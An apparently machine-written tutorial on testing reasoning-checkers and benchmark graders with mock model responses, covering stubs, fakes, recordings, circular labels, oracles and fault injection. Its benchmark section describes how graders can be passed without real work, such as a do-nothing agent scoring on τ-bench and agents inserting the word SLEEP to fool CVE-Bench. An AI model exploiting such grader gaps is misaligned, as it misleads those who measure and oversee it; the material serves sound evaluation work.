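# Testing automatic reasoning-checkers with mock language-model responses

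## Reasoning-checkers, mock responses and the parts of a test

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Given a problem, it usually writes out some working, called a reasoning trace, before it states an answer. A reasoning-checker, or checker, is a program that takes in a reasoning trace and either passes or flags it. Developers use checkers to choose the solutions a model should train on, to interrupt a model that has just written something false, and to grade models. Some checkers are short pattern-matching scripts, and others contain a language model.

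Checkers have bugs like any other software, so they need testing. Running a checker on fresh output from real models is slow and costs money, and the models may take a long time to produce the output that would expose a particular bug. Testers therefore often use mock responses, which they write by hand, generate with a program, or save from an earlier run. A checker can do very well on mock responses but badly on real ones, and results on mock responses alone don't reveal this.

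Checking the reasoning as well as the answer matters because a model can reach the right answer by bad steps. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a solution that contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 and still ends on the correct answer, 45. Zhang had a small model solve about 7,500 grade-school word problems eight times each, and automatic checks on the steps rejected roughly 34% of the solutions whose final answer was right. Zhang calls these solutions lucky guesses, but the figure measures how often the checks rejected a solution, which is not quite the same as how often the reasoning was bad.

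### Kinds of checker

The simplest kind is the answer matcher, which ignores the steps and compares the final answer with a reference. Zhang's matcher takes the number after four hash signs and accepts it if it is within a millionth of the correct one. *VerifyBench* (2025) reports that most existing systems rely on rules of this type, and notes that a strict match on the final answer can miss the quality of the reasoning process. An answer matcher is barely a reasoning-checker, but it takes little compute and is the baseline for judging the others.

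A step verifier judges the steps of a solution. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the verifier receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Many step verifiers are process reward models, which are trained to score each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with outcome reward models, which judge only final answers. A newer type, the generative verifier, writes out its reasoning about the solution before giving a verdict. A verifier that is good at spotting wrong answers may not be good at spotting wrong steps, so *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats the two abilities as different properties that need separate scores.

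A formal or symbolic checker translates reasoning steps into a notation in which a program can compute whether they hold. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) extracts equations from a model's text as the model writes and tests them with SymPy, a computer algebra library. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea outside mathematics, translating each step into first-order logic and using a solver called Z3 to check whether it follows from what is already established. Given that Charlie was born in 2005, and the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" follows and "Charlie is at most 15" does not. The drawback is limited coverage. On a set of tax-law questions, VeriCoT validated only 15.2% of traces, although 80% of the answers were right. Some of the remaining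 traces were presumably flawed, but others may just have been hard to translate into logic.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the judge compares a student's steps with a reference solution and labels conceptual and calculation errors. *EngTrace* also combines two kinds of checker. A SymPy arithmetic check runs first, and the judge reviews only the steps that this check has not flagged.

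Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the model's answer, and a trace can be sound without being faithful. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for it by changing the reasoning and questioning the model again. One of their problems says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original trace multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite one step so that 24% became 20%. The model under test continued from there to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Since the answer changed with the reasoning, the model was probably not ignoring it. Lanham and colleagues also cut traces short, paraphrased them, and replaced them with rows of dots. Each test is meant to detect a particular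 way reasoning can be unfaithful, not to establish faithfulness on its own.

### Words from software testing

The vocabulary comes from programmers, who were replacing inconvenient components in tests long before language models existed. Gerard Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, a chapter of his handbook *xUnit Test Patterns*, gave the name "test double", after film stunt doubles, to whatever replaces a component on which the program under test depends. A stunt double doesn't have to act well if he can do the stunt, and a test double likewise needs only the behaviour that the test requires.

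Two of Meszaros's varieties, the stub and the fake, carry over directly. A stub returns fixed responses whatever the prompt. A fake has simple working behaviour, so its response depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a word problem about a shop that has 48 apples, sells half of them and buys 10. If the tester changes the number to 60, a stub still returns the same paragraph about 48 apples. A fake might read the new number from the prompt, halve it, add 10 and write out both steps, giving 40. A recorded response is a real model's output that the tester saves once and replays in later tests. Meszaros has no separate word for this; the closest match in his chapter is a fake that returns remembered results so that a test does not break when the underlying data change.

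Meszaros defines a mock object as a test double that checks how the program under test calls it, but he acknowledged that people often use the term for stubs and sometimes for fakes. His cross-reference table, *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, lists authors who use "fake", "dummy" or "mock" for what he calls a stub. The term "mock response" follows the looser usage and covers scripted, generated and recorded outputs.

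A fixture is the fixed material a test runs on. For a checker, this is a mock response and its label. (The documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, uses "fixture" for the fake model itself.) The label is the verdict the checker should give, according to whoever or whatever assigned it. If the label rests on the same assumption as the checker, the test is circular, because it passes whether or not the assumption is true.

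### Why testers use mock responses

The first reasons to use mock responses are speed and cost. Each of Elimelech and colleagues' equation checks takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of ordinary processor time, so a thousand of them take about 25 seconds. Generating text with a model takes much longer. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) put 988 follow-up questions to a small model on a single graphics card, which took about 4.3 hours, or some 16 seconds a question. A developer will run a 25-second test after every change to the code, but few would run a four-hour test that often. If the model is a paid service, each run also costs money.

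A less obvious advantage of mock responses is repeatability, since a mock response is the same text every time. A real model's output can vary between runs even under greedy decoding, a setting in most models that always picks the most probable next piece of text. Zhang found that accuracy under this setting still drifted by one or two percentage points between runs, because the hardware did not always carry out its floating-point operations in the same order. Developers soon learn to ignore a test whose result changes when the code has not.

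Mock responses also let a tester see how a checker handles outputs that real models seldom produce. A capable model will hardly ever write 48 / 2 = 26, so a tester could sample for a long time before getting that line, but can type it in a few seconds. Meszaros uses the name Saboteur for a stub that feeds in invalid values and errors to test how the program handles them. With language models, such a stub might return a trace that breaks off mid-equation, or a paragraph of apology from a judge where the checker expects YES or NO.

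Meszaros warns that a program running with a test double is configured differently from the one its users will get, so at least one test should run without the double. He also warns that beginners commonly use a double to replace part of what they meant to test.

### Three places for a mock response

That second mistake is easy to make with a reasoning-checker because a mock response can be used in three places and serves a different purpose in each.

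The mock response can be the trace the checker reads. Every part of the checker then runs as it would in use, and only its input is artificial. Such a test can show that the checker gives the right verdict on that particular text.

A mock response can stand in for the reply of a judge model inside the checker. VeriCoT calls a language model to translate each step into logic, again to propose missing premises, and optionally once more to judge whether those premises are acceptable. If the model cannot find a usable translation, VeriCoT extends its vocabulary and tries again, up to three times, before it marks the step as untranslatable. A stub that returns nonsense on every call can show whether that limit works. The test covers the code around the judge, such as the code that builds the prompt and reads the verdict out of the reply. It doesn't show whether the real model translates well,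 because the stub replaces that model.

A mock can also replace the model in a faithfulness test. In Lanham and colleagues' procedure, the tester changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. A stub that always picks the same option will therefore look like a model that ignores its reasoning, however the tester edits the trace. To imitate a model that does use its reasoning, the tester needs a fake whose answer depends on the steps in the prompt.

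### An equation checker and three traces

A simple example of a checker finds every statement of the form "a op b = c" in a trace, where "op" is one of the four arithmetic operations, and recomputes the left-hand side. It flags the trace if any statement is false and passes it otherwise. Working systems contain similar checks. Zhang's arithmetic check looks for the same pattern but tolerates up to a fifth of the equations being false, to allow for parsing failures.

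The problem is the one about the shop with 48 apples, and the correct answer is 34. Three traces serve as mock responses.

| Trace | Steps | Label | Equation checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34 | sound | passes |
| Inserted error | 48 / 2 = 26, 26 + 10 = 36 | flawed | flags |
| Wrong operation | 48 − 2 = 46, 46 + 10 = 56 | flawed | passes |

A trace is sound if every step is justified, and flawed otherwise. In the inserted-error trace, the tester made the division wrong and carried the result into the second step, so only the first equation is false. In the wrong-operation trace, both equations are true, but the trace subtracts 2 where the problem calls for dividing by 2. Recomputing the equations will not reveal this mistake. An answer matcher with the reference answer 34 would flag both flawed traces, but it would also pass a trace that reached 34 through unjustified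 steps.

Hegde reports that a real model produced a trace just like the wrong-operation one. In the problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but the correct answer is $18. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their own checker can miss such errors, including misreadings, wrong strategies and valid calculations based on a mistaken premise.

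### Counting the errors

A checker can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which is passing a flawed trace, as the equation checker does with the wrong operation, and a false rejection, which is flagging a sound one. The table contains no false rejections, but they are easy to cause. If the sound trace had put its working on a single line, 48 / 2 + 10 = 34, a checker with a carelessly written pattern would match only "2 + 10 = 34", compute 12, and flag a correct solution. Rounding also causes false rejections if the checker requires exact equality, since 10 / 3 is not exactly 3.33. EngTrace's arithmetic check accepts any correct rounding at the precision shown, and it flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it read in 2,250 reference solutions.

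Two rates summarise a checker's behaviour over a set of labelled traces:

- Sensitivity = flawed traces flagged / all flawed traces
- Specificity = sound traces passed / all sound traces

On the three traces, sensitivity is 1/2 and specificity is 1/1. The share of flawed traces the checker accepts is one minus sensitivity, and the share of sound traces it rejects is one minus specificity. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because a checker that flags every trace has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

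For this reason researchers often combine the two. ProcessBench, a standard test set for step verifiers, uses their harmonic mean under the name F1, which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes as a balance between catching errors and wrongly flagging correct reasoning. For the equation checker, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Published rates may be defined differently, however. Zhou and colleagues count a correct solution as the "positive" case, so their true positive rate is specificity as defined here. Their true negative rate is stricter than sensitivity because the verifier must also name the right step.

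Sensitivity also depends on which flawed traces are in the set. Adding nine more inserted errors to the table would raise the equation checker's sensitivity from 50% to 91% without any change to the checker. Real models produce their own mix of flawed traces. Hegde collected wrong answers from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on one set of grade-school problems, and 67.1% of them had traces whose stated equations were all true. Across the traces for all the wrong answers, the equation checker could not have reached a sensitivity above 33%.

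## What a passed or failed mock test shows

Suppose the equation checker's developer wants to test it on more than three traces. She writes correct solutions to twenty word problems and labels them sound. Then she copies each solution, changes the result of one equation, carries the new number through to the end, and labels the copies flawed. The checker passes all twenty originals and flags all twenty copies, so its sensitivity, specificity and F1 are all 1.

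The researcher could have predicted this score before running the test. Her checker assumes that flawed reasoning contains a false equation, and she made each flawed trace by inserting a false equation. Only a bug in the code could have produced a different score.

The problem is hard to see because every label in the test is correct. The copies really are flawed and the originals really are sound. The trouble is in which traces she chose:

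| | All equations true | Some equation false |
|---|---|---|
| Sound traces | 20 | 0 |
| Flawed traces | 0 | 20 |

A checker that follows the rule perfectly can go wrong only on traces that belong in the two empty cells. The wrong-operation trace, which subtracts 2 from 48 instead of halving it, belongs at the bottom left. A trace containing the line "48 / 2 = 26 cannot be right, because 26 × 2 = 52" belongs at the top right, since the step is justified but includes a false equation. Adding twenty wrong-operation traces would lower sensitivity from 100% to 50% without any change to the code.

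Tests of ordinary programs can have the same gap. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Passing a test on random negative inputs doesn't show that a program computes ReLU correctly, because a program that always returns zero would pass too.

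### Why agreement is guaranteed

The argument also applies to rules that don't involve equations. For any trace x, A(x) is 1 if the author's rule marks the trace as flawed and 0 if it does not. T(x) is the truth about the same trace, C(x) is the checker's verdict and L(x) is the label. If the checker implements the rule without bugs, C(x) = A(x). If the author also assigns labels by the rule, L(x) = A(x). So C(x) = L(x) for every trace, and agreement is 100%. This score doesn't depend on T(x), so it would be the same whether the rule were right about every trace or about none.

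Only labels obtained independently of A can lower the score. Let a be the share of traces on which the checker is wrong, b the share on which the label is wrong, and c the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, a checker and a label that are both wrong about a trace agree with each other. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = a + b − 2c

In a circular test all the errors are shared, so a = b = c and the disagreement is zero however large a is. With perfect labels, b and c are zero, so the disagreement equals a, the checker's error rate on those traces.

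Labels from people usually fall in between. Suppose the checker is wrong on 20% of traces and the labels are wrong on 10%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of traces and agreement is 74%. If the checker is also wrong on every mislabelled trace, agreement rises to 90%, although the checker is still right only 80% of the time.

In measurement theory, random errors damage a measure's reliability, while systematic errors damage its validity, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They argue that early studies of language-model judges mostly relied on correlation with human ratings, which might not be valid either. Caban (2026) makes a similar point in *Measurement Without Validity* about raters who score conversations with simulated customers. If the simulation is distorted, perfect agreement among the raters shows only that they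 agree about distorted material.

Independent labels are necessary, but the author's table shows that they are not enough, because a stranger could have labelled her forty traces and reached the same verdicts. The traces also have to come from a source other than the rule. Authors often build the same assumption into the checker and the test without noticing, for instance by using the same language model to write both.

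### Three claims

The score of 40 out of 40 still supports something. What it supports depends on which of three claims the author wants to make.

The weakest claim a passed test can support is that the code does what its author intended. Labels assigned by the rule are adequate for testing this, because the rule states what she intended. The forty passes support the claim for equations written the way she wrote them. A failure would mean either a bug in the code or a mistake in the fixture. For example, a pattern that misreads the one-line solution 48 / 2 + 10 = 34 is a bug, because that line satisfies the rule.

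A bigger claim is that the rule matches soundness on a stated class of traces, such as complete written solutions to two-step arithmetic problems. To test this, someone has to label the traces by comparing their steps with the problem, and the traces have to represent the whole class. The wrong-operation trace is enough to refute the claim, while each pass adds only a little support. For example, if the author draws twenty flawed traces at random from the class, a checker that misses 14% of flawed traces would still flag all twenty about one time in twenty.

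The author can always defend her rule by narrowing the class of solutions it covers. For example, the equation rule is right almost by definition on two-step solutions whose only possible fault is a miscalculated result. Such a claim is honest as long as she states the class, but it is much less interesting.

Users usually care about a third claim, that the checker works on the outputs of the models they have. This depends on which flawed traces those models produce. A checker can score 40 out of 40 on the author's own traces and still have sensitivity as low as the equation checker would have had on Hegde's LLaMA-2 answers. A pass on invented traces is therefore very weak evidence about a named model. A pass on a sample of that model's outputs with independent labels would be stronger evidence. A failure on an invented trace identifies a weakness, but how much the weakness matters depends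 on how often the model writes something similar.

### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

A single flawed trace that the checker misses refutes the claim that it flags every flawed trace. A pass shows only that the checker handled the tested trace correctly. To extend that result to other traces, the tester has to assume that they resemble the tested one in whatever respect matters to the checker. Testing 20,000 traces with altered results instead of twenty would still not show whether the checker catches wrong operations.

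Failures also take less knowledge to recognise. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a program that computes cosines. A tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 can still reject an answer of 4.2, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. An answer of 0.5 is in that range but could still be wrong.

The claim that a checker catches 90% of flawed traces allows for some misses, so a single miss does not refute it. Testing the claim requires measuring the catch rate on a suitable sample. A failed test also counts against the checker only if the trace is labeled correctly, so it makes sense to reread the trace before changing the code.

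### An agent that does nothing

One of the clearest examples of a refuting mock comes from benchmarks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases and web browsers. Each benchmark has a grader that decides whether the agent completed its task, and the grader can fail in the same ways as a reasoning-checker. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the intended ability, or could not pass even with it. They also found that seven, though not all the same ones, had graders whose verdicts did not reliably indicate success.

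In τ-bench, one of the ten, agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The grader compares the final database with the expected state and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. Some requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

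Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that does nothing and returns immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark was released, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the original release had 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, so the idle agent passed about 19 and 7 of them respectively. It also did well on the benchmark's measure of consistency, which requires success in every one of several attempts at a task. Its airline score stayed at 38% however many attempts were required, because doing nothing has the same result each time.

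Here rule A is "the database ends in the expected state", and the truth is whether the agent handled the request properly. The two differ whenever the right final state is also the starting state. According to Zhu and colleagues, the benchmark's builders had checked the expected results by hand and supplied reference solutions. Running those solutions through the grader would not have exposed the problem, because a proper refusal and an idle agent both leave the database unchanged. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) notes that a benchmark can verify an outcome without showing whether the information the agent gathered had anything to do with it.

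A grader that uses a language model can make the same mistake. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks because the judge model accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench as overestimating performance by 38%. This is true of the idle agent, whose passes show that an agent can pass without being competent. It is not necessarily true of the GPT-4o agent, which may have looked up the bookings and refused for the right reasons on some of the same tasks. To find out how many of GPT-4o's passes were undeserved, someone would have to read what it did.

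Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had published results for anything like a trivial agent, in its case a search engine. Zhu and colleagues recommend that all benchmarks publish such results. They also wrote an example report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, in which a do-nothing agent scores 0%. A benchmark's builders want this result, but it tests for only one kind of mistake. The same report lists 11.65% of the reference queries as incorrect.

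Others have since corrected τ-bench, so these figures describe its original release. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists a subset of 26 of the 50 tasks, leaving out those with wrong answer keys or faulty descriptions. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, the 2026 version of the benchmark has more than 75 task fixes. Even with a correct answer key, an agent that does nothing will still pass a task if the right outcome is an unchanged database and the grader checks nothing else.

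### Where the expected result comes from

Software researchers call the source of a test's expected result a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of more than three decades of work, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. They also define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, but acknowledge that nobody can have one except in trivial cases. In the notation above, T is the ground truth and the label L is the oracle the tester has.

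In a test of a reasoning-checker, the checker is an oracle for the model's reasoning, and the label is an oracle for the checker. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. (This sense of "sound" is unrelated to sound traces.) A false acceptance therefore shows that a checker is not sound, and a false rejection shows that it is not complete.

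In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker described the hardest case: programs that "were written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A checker for real model outputs is in much the same position, because a developer who already had reliable verdicts on all the traces would not need it. She does know the correct verdict on a trace when she has inserted the error herself, but that error reflects her own idea of what errors look like, which may be what needs testing.

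Davis and Weyuker introduced an older remedy for such programs, the pseudo-oracle. A separate team writes a second version of the program, perhaps in a different language, and the tester compares the outputs. Barr and colleagues' formula for a pseudo-oracle requires the two versions to be different and independently produced. Labels assigned by rule A don't meet that condition, because the tester is comparing the rule with itself. Even with a real second version, the comparison can miss an error if both teams make the same mistake, which the quantity c in the formula above represents.

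Testers can also use a partial oracle, which detects some wrong results even when the right ones are unknown. Barr and colleagues discuss metamorphic relations, which should hold between several runs of the same program. For example, a program that computes eˣ should give results for 0.3 and −0.3 that multiply to 1. Similarly, a checker's verdict should stay the same if "48 / 2 = 26" becomes "half of 48 is 26". The equation checker flags the first but passes the second, because it detects no equation there. The tester can tell that one of the two verdicts is wrong without a label for either trace.

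A test's author can recognize some failures without knowing the subject. Barr and colleagues use the term implicit oracle for general knowledge such as the fact that a crash is nearly always an error. If the checker crashes on an empty trace or on "48 / 0 = 7", the author has found a bug without deciding whether the reasoning was sound.

### Two objections

If a claim concerns a named model, a failure on a trace that no model would ever write may prove little. For example, a trace with ten thousand nested brackets might exhaust the checker's parser, and a developer could reasonably leave that bug for later. But people are not very good at guessing what models will never write. The wrong-operation trace looks like something a tester would invent, yet Hegde found a model making the same kind of mistake in the problem about the ducks.

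Zhu and colleagues describe a similar case in their work on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one of the attacks, the agent slips a SLEEP command into a database query and learns from the delay in the reply. The grader counted the attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had executed the command. Agents could therefore pass by adding the word anywhere, even in a query that would sound contrived as a test case, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. The objection that test cases are contrived is weaker still for checkers that select training data, because a model trained on whatever the checker passes may learn to write traces it would almost never have written before.

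The do-nothing agent is a useful mock, even though nobody would deploy it, because it isolates one weakness in the grader, which gives credit for an unchanged database. A real agent that misunderstood the request and gave up would get the same credit. The weakness therefore affects real agents too, although the 38% figure applies only to the mock.

Circular tests cannot fail while the code follows the rule, but they are useful because code changes, and programmers rely on tests like them every day. Suppose the author edits the equation checker to recognise "÷" as well as "/", and accidentally stops it from reading division at all. The checker will now accept her altered-result traces with a wrong division, the score will fall below 40, and she will find the mistake within seconds. The tests would catch this mistake whether or not the rule is true.

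Barr and colleagues say this practice, regression testing, rests on an implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing behaviour. The assumption is reasonable when the change is only meant to fix a bug or tidy the code, but not when the requirements change, because the new version should then give a different verdict on some of the old inputs.

A regression test can fail because a reasoning-checker has improved, if the test's label came from the checker's own earlier verdict. Suppose the author saved the wrong-operation trace with the checker's verdict, "sound", as its label. Later she teaches the checker to compare each operation with the wording of the problem, and it correctly flags the trace, so the test fails. If she trusts the label, she will undo the improvement to restore her perfect score. It helps to record whether each fixture's label came from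 the checker's rule or from someone who read the trace, because a failure on the first kind may only mean that the rule has changed.

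## Replacing the model calls with scripted, rule-driven and recorded responses

The equation checker misses the wrong-operation trace because it never compares the steps with the problem. One fix is to add a judge model. For each step, the new checker sends the judge a prompt containing the problem, the whole solution, and the words "Step to judge" followed by the step. The judge replies in JSON with either `{"verdict": "justified"}` or `{"verdict": "unjustified"}`. The checker flags the trace if any step is unjustified.

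A mock judge lets the developer test the surrounding code, which might build the wrong prompt, misread a reply or lose a verdict.

*Avoiding Mocks*, a post by the web consultancy Lincoln Loop, recommends replacing the model behind a library instead of the application's call to the library, so that the library's own code still runs in the test. The post describes an application that called a LangChain object as if it were a function. LangChain 1.0 no longer allows this, so the real code would crash, but a test that mocked that call would still pass.

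### A scripted list of replies

The simplest replacement is a stub that returns prewritten replies in order, one per call, whatever the prompts contain.

A script is good for testing how the checker reads and combines verdicts. If the three replies are "justified", "unjustified" and "justified", the checker should flag the trace. It will wrongly pass the trace if it keeps only the last verdict, or if it searches each reply for the string "justified", which "unjustified" also contains.

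Most toolkits for building on language models include a mock of this kind, but the mocks differ in what they do when the scripted responses run out. NVIDIA's *Testing Your Guardrails Configuration* covers the mock in NeMo Guardrails, which adds safety rules to chatbots. Genkit's *Testing your AI logic* and AI SDK's *Testing* cover the mocks in those two general toolkits, and LangChain has two mocks that behave differently.

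| Mock | After the last reply |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA, FakeLLMModel | raises an error |
| LangChain, GenericFakeChatModel | fails, because its iterator is exhausted |
| LangChain, FakeListChatModel | starts again from the first reply |
| Genkit, mockModel | repeats the last reply |
| AI SDK, mockValues helper | repeats the last value |

Suppose a bug makes the checker send every step twice. With a script of three "justified" replies, the first two mocks in the table stop the test at the fourth call. The others supply six "justified" replies, so the checker passes the trace as expected and the developer pays for twice as many judge calls as needed. NVIDIA advises treating an unexpected extra call as a real bug. Genkit and the AI SDK both record calls, so a test using a mock that repeats itself can compare the number of calls with the number of steps.

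Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models, includes a mock model, `mockllm/model`. The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations that run on Inspect, tells contributors to use this mock so that tests are deterministic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it by default in the end-to-end tests of its own evaluation system. Those tests replace only the model and still run the task's real scorer.

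### A fake that chooses its reply from the prompt

A fake's reply depends on the prompt. In Genkit, the tester can supply a function that receives the request and returns a reply. Akka's *Class TestModelProvider* lets the tester specify replies for inputs that meet certain conditions. Inspect users can write their own model provider, whose `generate()` method receives the full list of messages, according to UK AISI's *Model APIs*.

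For the apples problem, the fake could be a table with four entries, one for each step of the sound trace and the wrong-operation trace. It returns "unjustified" for 48 − 2 = 46, "justified" for the other three, and an error for anything else. If the checker skips the first step of the wrong-operation trace and sends the second one twice, the fake never returns "unjustified". The checker then passes a flawed trace, and the test correctly fails. The table also works when the checker sends its requests in parallel. A scripted list would return replies in the order that requests arrive, which may change from run to run.

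Fakes can reach code that fixed replies don't reach. Pydantic's *Testing and Evals* describes a weather application whose mock model always supplied a past date, so the code that fetches forecasts never ran. The solution was to let the tester write a function that picks the date.

The drawback is that a fake is a program and can have bugs. Each prompt contains the whole solution, so a fake that searches the entire prompt for "48 − 2 = 46" will find a match on every call, whichever step is being judged. It has to search only the text after "Step to judge".

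A fake that recomputes the equation instead of using the table could handle any step, but it would mark 48 − 2 = 46 as justified, which is the mistake the developer added the judge to avoid. Even with the right table, the test can't show that the real judge would give the same verdicts.

### A recorded response

A real judge's replies can be messier than a developer's scripted ones. The judge might put a sentence before the JSON, wrap the JSON in code fences, or capitalize "Justified". A recording preserves these quirks, so it can expose a parser that only works on tidy replies.

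Llama Stack's *Record-Replay System* describes a system that intercepts each request to the model and computes a hash from it, a short string that identifies the request. The system stores the real response under that hash and returns it whenever the same request comes up again. In OGX, a project with a nearly identical guide, replay is the default, so an ordinary test run uses the stored responses.

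If the developer changes the prompt, the hash changes too and the system finds no recording. This gives some protection against sending the wrong text, but a mismatch only shows that the request is different, whether the developer corrected a typo or accidentally deleted the judge's instructions. Llama Stack suggests looking at the details of the recorded request when this happens. A developer who records again without checking may save the judge's replies to a broken prompt and use them as the new standard.

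A system that looks up responses by hash alone won't catch a checker that sends the first step three times, because it will find a valid recording each time. Recordings also contain only what the model wrote when they were made, so they include no failures if the service didn't fail that day. They go out of date when the model changes.

### Simulated faults

The tester can also make the mock judge fail on purpose:

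| Fault | What the mock supplies | A bug it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | a timeout error, or a reply after a long delay | the checker crashes and loses the earlier verdicts |
| Refusal | "I can't say whether this step is unjustified" | the checker finds the word "unjustified" and flags the trace |
| Truncated text | "The step would be justified if the" | the checker finds the word "justified" and accepts the step |
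| Malformed JSON | `{"verdict": unjustified` | the checker skips the step and passes the trace |

In each case the checker should report that it has no verdict. Passing the trace by default causes false acceptances, and flagging it causes false rejections. If the judge is down for a whole run, a checker that passes by default will have a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and someone looking only at the number of flags may conclude that the model's reasoning has improved.

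The tools differ in how much control they give over when errors occur. In Genkit, the tester can put an error at any point in the script, for example after one successful reply. NVIDIA's test helper raises a given exception on every call, so it suits tests of a judge that stays down, but not of one that recovers on the second try.

A mock that raises a timeout error tests the code that handles the error, but not the timer that should produce it. Testing the timer requires a mock that responds slowly. The AI SDK's simulated stream accepts a delay before the first piece of text and another between pieces.

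A refusal may appear as a stop reason rather than an apology. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, when the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude 5 models decline a request, Inspect reports the stop reason "content_filter". A mock refusal should therefore set this field as well as the text. Inspect can also send refused requests to a different Claude model. The checker then gets its verdict from that model, so the developer may want her code to record which model replied.

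Fault tests can't show how often any of these faults will occur, and they cover only the faults that the developer thought of.

### A test with one malformed reply

Suppose the developer decides that an unreadable reply should not stop the checker. It should go on to the remaining steps, and if it finds no unjustified step, it should report "no verdict" for the trace. She could test this as follows:

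```
problem = "A shop has 48 apples, sells half of them and buys 10.
           How many does it have now?"
steps   = ["48 / 2 = 24", "24 + 10 = 34", "The shop has 34 apples"]

judge = ScriptedJudge([
    '{"verdict": "justified"}',
    '{"verdict": justified',
    '{"verdict": "justified"}' ])

result = check(problem, steps, judge)

assert result.outcome == "no verdict"
assert result.unreadable_steps == [2]
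assert judge.call_count == 3
```

An `assert` line makes the test fail if its condition is false. The first catches a checker that treats the unreadable reply as a pass or a flag. The second checks that the report identifies the right step, and the third catches a checker that stops after the error. If the developer wants the checker to retry after an unreadable reply, she needs a fourth reply in the script and a count of 4.

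The test has a serious weakness because it doesn't check which step the checker sends to the judge. Suppose a bug in the loop makes the checker send "48 / 2 = 24" all three times. The scripted judge still returns the same three replies, so all three assertions hold. In use, this checker would judge only the first step of every trace, so it would pass any trace whose first step is correct, however good the real judge was.

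### Checking the prompts

The remedy is to have the mock save each prompt and to compare the saved prompts with what the checker should have sent:

```
for i in 1 to 3:
    assert step_to_judge(judge.prompts[i]) == steps[i]
    assert problem in judge.prompts[i]
```

The function `step_to_judge` returns the text after the words "Step to judge". Searching the whole prompt for a step would not be enough, because every prompt contains all the steps.

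Lincoln Loop demonstrates the same problem with a small web application that should forward a user's question to a model. The first version ignored the user's question and always sent "What is the meaning of life?" Its test still passed because the stub returned the expected answer regardless of the message it received. When the post was written, LangChain's fake models offered no way to inspect incoming messages, so Lincoln Loop extended one to save them. A second test posted a different question and compared it with the saved message. This test failed until the developer fixed the code.

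Some tools now have this built in. Genkit's mock stores a separate copy of every request. If the checker keeps adding messages to a single list, saving requests without copying them might leave every saved request showing the final list. Genkit also has an echo model, which returns the prompt as its reply. NVIDIA recommends checking prompts to catch changes that silently drop an instruction.

*Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (Zhu, Terragni and colleagues, 2025) explains why checking a program's output isn't enough. In one example, a program downloads a file, tries again if the download fails, and saves the result to a database. It returns "true" on success, but a test has to check the calls that the mocks received to see whether the program used the right address and saved anything. Among 4,652 tests from 11 popular Java projects, 41% of those that used test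 doubles included checks on calls.

The developers of those projects, however, verified only 9% of the calls to test doubles. Zhu, Terragni and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 31% of the tests from one automatic generator raised false alarms because they checked every call. To avoid such false alarms, tests of the judge can check only the parts of the prompt that affect the verdict, such as the problem, the step and the main instruction. A test that compares the whole prompt word for word will fail after any edit, even a change in punctuation.

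### Differences in form

A judge's real replies can differ from the mock ones, and the trace can also arrive in a form that the developer didn't expect.

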